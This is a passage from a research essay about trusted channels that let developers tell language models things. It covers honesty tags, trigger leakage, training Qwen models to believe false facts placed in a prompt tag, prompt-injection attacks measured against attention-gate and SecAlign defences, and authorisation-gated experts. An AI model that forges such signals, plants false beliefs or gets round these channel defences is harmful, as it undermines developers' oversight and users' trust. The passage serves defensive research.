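More reliable activation would hardly help, since the share would still be about 2% with *a* at 100%. The share depends mainly on *f*, which would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half the responses to be genuine, and to about 1 in a million for 99% of them to be. *Backdoor4Good* counted experiments with leakage of up to 4% as successful.

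Such low rates are also hard to verify. If a tester tries *n* independent messages without the marker and sees no false responses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about three million messages with no false responses. Even that result would apply only to messages like those tested, whereas an attacker would look for the messages most likely to fool the model.

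A filter can help if false responses come mainly from strings that resemble the marker. If it removed 99% of the messages that would cause a false response, about 50 false responses would remain in the example, and about two thirds of all responses would be genuine. But a filter for similar strings would miss a message that causes a false response through its style.

### Learning which marker to trust

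A model can learn in training that one marker accompanies more useful text than another. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known demonstration, from experiments first released in 2023. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on questions and answers about famous people whose names they had replaced with made-up aliases. Separate training examples linked aliases to names, and each of these definitions began with one of two random six-character tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers in the data, and those with the second never did.

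In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, some with the first tag and some with the second. This time all the definitions were correct for the later test questions, but the model still answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the first tag. The difference was small but statistically clear. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how much the model learned from text in the second stage.

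They suggest an explanation based on gradients. A training step of size η on a definition *d* changes the loss on a question *q* by roughly

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_q \approx -\eta\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_q \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}_d$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. After the first stage, the gradients for new definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with those for the matching questions. The effect weakened when each update used a larger batch of examples, as the explanation predicts, but larger batches also made the model worse overall. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not consider the cause settled.

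Two of their other results matter for trusted channels. When the tags were right about 95% of the time instead of always, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true ones with the bad tag, so it relied more on the tag than on whether a definition agreed with the answers. When they asked directly for the person behind a new alias, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the good tag. They can't explain this, but it suggests that the model may have learned to discount the bad tag more than to trust the good one.

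This effect concerns what a model stores in its weights, whereas an honesty tag has to work in a prompt. When the researchers put the definitions in the prompt with the questions, the model used them directly and implicit meta-learning did not occur. The experiment still suggests that letting honesty tags appear beside falsehoods in pretraining data is risky, since how much the model relied on tagged text depended on how often text with that tag was right.

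Later work is mixed on how well models use signs of reliability. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the 2023 result as inference, in which the model works out from other training examples which source is reliable. But an explicit warning can fail where the random tag succeeded. In *Negation Neglect* (2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues report that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them believe the claim. One possible reason is that the random tags helped to predict other training examples, and models learn little from a warning that doesn't.

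Models also use sources inconsistently when the information is in the prompt. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that they struggle to disregard untrustworthy sources, although the trust they place in different sources roughly matches the researchers' own judgement. According to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models prefer more credible sources when facts conflict, but their stated preferences differ considerably from their behaviour. This is a problem for Forethought's plan to check a model's understanding of the honesty policy by asking it questions, because a model could explain the tags correctly and still not act on them.

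### A tag that makes a model believe anything

A developer can also train a model to believe whatever a tag contains, even if it is false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, did this to create models for safety tests. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents written as if some claim, usually a false one, were true, and put that claim in a "facts" tag in the system prompt. They then put new false claims in the tag. Given the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this, and calculated that the company was 28 years old.

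The researchers measured belief by how often a model acted on a new fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Belief was weaker when users challenged it. Ordinary prompts have the same weakness. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that models often abandon a false fact from the prompt in a debate, but tend to keep one learned by fine-tuning.

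The model's belief in the false facts depended fully on the tag only under certain training settings. At the lowest of three learning rates, the model believed the facts only when they were in the tag. At the two higher rates, it also believed them without the tag (leakage). The mixture of training data also mattered, and models trained only on the documents had leakage of 56–77%. To prevent this, Sutradhar and Roger added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, all answered by the original model.

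A larger, 27-billion-parameter model acted on about 90% of the facts, but in at most 20% of cases did so without mentioning the prompt. It had mostly learned to comply with the tag. Compliance may be enough for a channel that carries instructions, but a company that wants a model to believe a sincere offer needs more.

Training of this kind would make an honesty tag effective but not trustworthy, because the model would believe a forged statement between the tags as readily as a true one. The channel's reliability would depend entirely on who could write in it. Sutradhar and Roger recommend the method for research but not for deployed models. Forethought lists as an open question how its policy should treat beliefs that a company implants by fine-tuning or by altering activations.

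### Attention gates driven by trust labels

Three designs from 2026 move the signal out of the text, so that no wording can imitate it. The first, from *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), defends against prompt injections in web pages and other outside text. Software labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. It normally labels system prompts and user messages as trusted and tool output as untrusted.

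The labels control a gate in each attention head. If a head would give token *j* a share *a<sub>j</sub>* of its attention, the gated share is

$$\tilde a_j = \frac{a_j\,\sigma(g_{c,c_j})}{\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(g_{c,c_i})}$$

where *c* is the label of the token that is reading, *c<sub>j</sub>* the label of the token it reads, *g* a learned number for that pair of labels, and σ a function that turns it into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an instruction in a web page. With a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request gets 0.5 / 0.55, or 91% of the attention, and the instruction gets 9%.

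The design guarantees that text can't change its own label, but the model may still follow untrusted instructions, because a gate never closes completely and training determines how far it closes. Shilov and colleagues trained only the gates, using pairs of replies in which one obeyed an injected instruction and the other did not. For Llama-3.3-70B, this meant training 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign, a defence based on fine-tuning with the same data.

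They tested both defences against language models that they had trained to write successful injections. The table shows the strongest attacker's success rate and each Llama model's accuracy on maths problems when the prompt included one worked example.

| Defence | Successful attacks, GPT-OSS-20B | Successful attacks, Llama-3.3-70B | Maths with one example, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 94% |
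| SecAlign | 85% | 82% | 2% |
| Attention gates | 10% | 1% | 93% |

The last column shows how a model can learn the wrong condition from narrow training data. SecAlign's data contained only single requests, and the model trained on it often answered the worked example instead of the real question. The gates learned from the same data without this side effect. Shilov and colleagues attribute the difference to how little the gates' training could change. This suggests that a developer can make a condition more exact by limiting what is trainable, as well as by adding contrastive examples.

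The attack figures probably overstate the protection. The attackers seldom succeeded against the gates during training, so they had few successes to learn from. A different attack, with full access to the weights, still succeeded on half the test cases, though it needed about three times as much computing as against the undefended model. The gates also reduced performance on some tasks. On one of four agent benchmarks, the share of tasks that Llama completed fell from 34% to 18%. In a test that required GPT-OSS-20B to report injections in emails, the reporting rate fell from 11% to 3%, perhaps because the model now attended less to them.

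The gates address one weakness of role tags. In the gated GPT-OSS-20B, linear probes like those Ye and colleagues used recognised tool output much better and classified injected instructions as user text less often. But someone else must decide which sources deserve trust, because the gates only enforce that decision. They also don't suit tasks in which the model should follow outside instructions, such as those for installing software.

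### Private experts behind an authorisation bit

In the second design, a signal determines which weights the model may use. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026) applies this design to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert and runs only the highest-scoring few. Huang and Singh added private experts to two layers and trained only these, leaving the original model unchanged.

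A server outside the model sets an authorisation bit τ for each request. Before the router chooses, the software adds a mask *m* to every expert's score:

$$m_e(\tau)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \tau=1 \text{ and } e \text{ is private}\\ 0 & \text{if } \tau=0 \text{ and } e \text{ is public}\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A score of minus infinity can never be among the highest, so in those layers an authorised request uses only private experts and any other request uses only public ones. The software treats a missing or malformed authorisation as a refusal, and nothing in the prompt can change the bit.

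An unauthorised request is guaranteed to run no private expert, provided that the server, the routing code and the rest of the trusted system work correctly. Huang and Singh tried to break this guarantee in 64 scenarios, including prompts that imitated a privileged role and batches that mixed authorised and unauthorised requests. In 96 cases that called for refusal, no private expert ran. By the calculation above, 96 successes alone would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3%. The evidence is stronger because the mask rules out private experts by construction, so the tests only had to check that the software applied it properly.

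A switch outside the prompt doesn't guarantee this result. The researchers also trained a LoRA adapter of the same size and put a similar authorisation check in front of it. The adapter's modules still ran 1,225 times on requests that should have had no access. That was only 0.04% of the count for authorised requests, but it shows why a developer should measure what runs as well as check that the switch is off.

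What the private experts contribute is still learned, and their usefulness varied. The experiments trained them to use software tools:

| Model and test | Without private experts | With private experts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, problems similar to the training data | 56% | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, a separate set of problems | 51% | 72% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, problems with complex constraints | 15.0% | 14.4% |
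| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, problems similar to its training data | 9% | 36% |

Blocking the private experts doesn't remove the ability altogether, because the model could already solve some of these problems without them. The design controls access only to what the new weights add. Like inoculation adapters, it keeps a behaviour in a separate part of the network, but the private experts stay in the deployed model and a server can switch them on for a single request.

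### Least-privilege models

The third design gives the model an adjustable level of access instead of an on-off switch. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) apply the security principle of least privilege, under which each request should get only the access it needs. In their system, a monitor collects signals about the request, an allocator turns them into a privilege level *g*, and an enforcer restricts the model's computation to that level.

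To build the enforcer, they replace a weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones, *B* and *A*, much as a LoRA adapter does. At level *g*, the model uses only the first *g* columns of *B* and rows of *A*:

$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_{(:,i)}\,A_{(i,:)}$$

Each additional level adds one term. At the highest level the model uses the whole product. Lowering the level reduces the rank of the matrix, which limits how many independent directions its output can have. Cutting terms from a finished model can damage it badly, so in each training step the researchers fine-tune the two matrices at both the full level and a randomly chosen lower one.

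The software guarantees the limit on rank because it never uses the remaining terms, but which abilities disappear at a given level depends on training and has to be measured. In a 1-billion-parameter model that checked whether brackets were balanced, lowering the level reduced accuracy most on the hardest problems. In a 500-million-parameter Qwen model, Rauba and colleagues found layers where lowering the rank hurt performance on chemistry, or on chemistry and biology, but largely preserved other subjects. They consider this overwhelming evidence that selective control is feasible, but results from models this small don't establish that it would work on a frontier model's capabilities. They also warn that users might recover a suppressed ability through clever prompts or further fine-tuning, and that the method doesn't guarantee safety by itself.

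Unlike the other two designs, the allocator may let a user raise the level by choosing the right words. This can happen if it sets the level from the content of the request or the model's own uncertainty, as in some of the experiments. If it uses the user's verified account instead, no prompt can influence the result.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who can produce the signal? | How exactly does the model respond? | What happens if it fails? |
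|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty string | Anyone can type it, but a filter decides whether it reaches the model | Unmeasured; depends on training | A forged string makes a lie credible; an unrecognised one leaves a true offer in doubt |
| Honesty tags | Administrators, if the filter works | Unmeasured; the draft calls for training on near-copies | The same, though logs may reveal misuse |
| Attention gates | The software that labels the tokens | The label is exact, but its effect is learned; up to 10% of attacks by trained attackers succeeded | A wrong label gives an attacker's text full influence; a weak gate lets some instructions through |
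| Private experts | The authorisation server | No private expert ran in 96 refused cases; what the experts do is learned | Missing authorisation means refusal; a compromised server gives access |
| Least-privilege models | The allocator, which may depend on the prompt | The rank limit is exact; its effect on abilities is learned | Too low a level harms ordinary work; too high a level leaves unneeded abilities available |

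Moving the signal out of the text makes it much harder to forge, but doesn't by itself lower the rate of false responses. Even if a server labelled administrators' messages in a way that no user could reproduce, the model might still believe an unlabelled message that sounded official. As with role tags, the developer would still need contrastive examples that put the same words in labelled and unlabelled messages.

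Private experts come closest to solving this, because the authorisation controls the response as well as the signal. A behaviour that exists only in the private experts can't appear in response to an unauthorised request, whatever the prompt. Password-locked inoculation leaves the unwanted behaviour in weights that every request uses, and some wrong passwords triggered it. But private experts require control of the server. Anyone who runs a copy of the weights can set the bit to 1, so the method doesn't protect an open-weight model.

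The designs also differ in which mistakes they make likely. Private experts treat a missing signal as a refusal, and a trusted channel should likewise leave the model as cautious as in any other conversation when the signal is missing. This is the safer default because a developer can usually repeat a true message that the model didn't believe, but may be unable to undo what the model did because of a forged one.

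No one has tested whether any of these designs would make a model believe a sincere offer from its developer. The three newer ones were built to control instructions and capabilities, and they protect the channel only against outsiders. The company sets the trust labels and the authorisation bit, so they give a model no more reason than a tag would to believe that the company is telling the truth. Forethought's draft addresses this problem with logs, published reports and protection for whistleblowers, but its compliance officer works for the company. An outside auditor with access to the logs would give the public and future models better evidence that the company had kept its promise.
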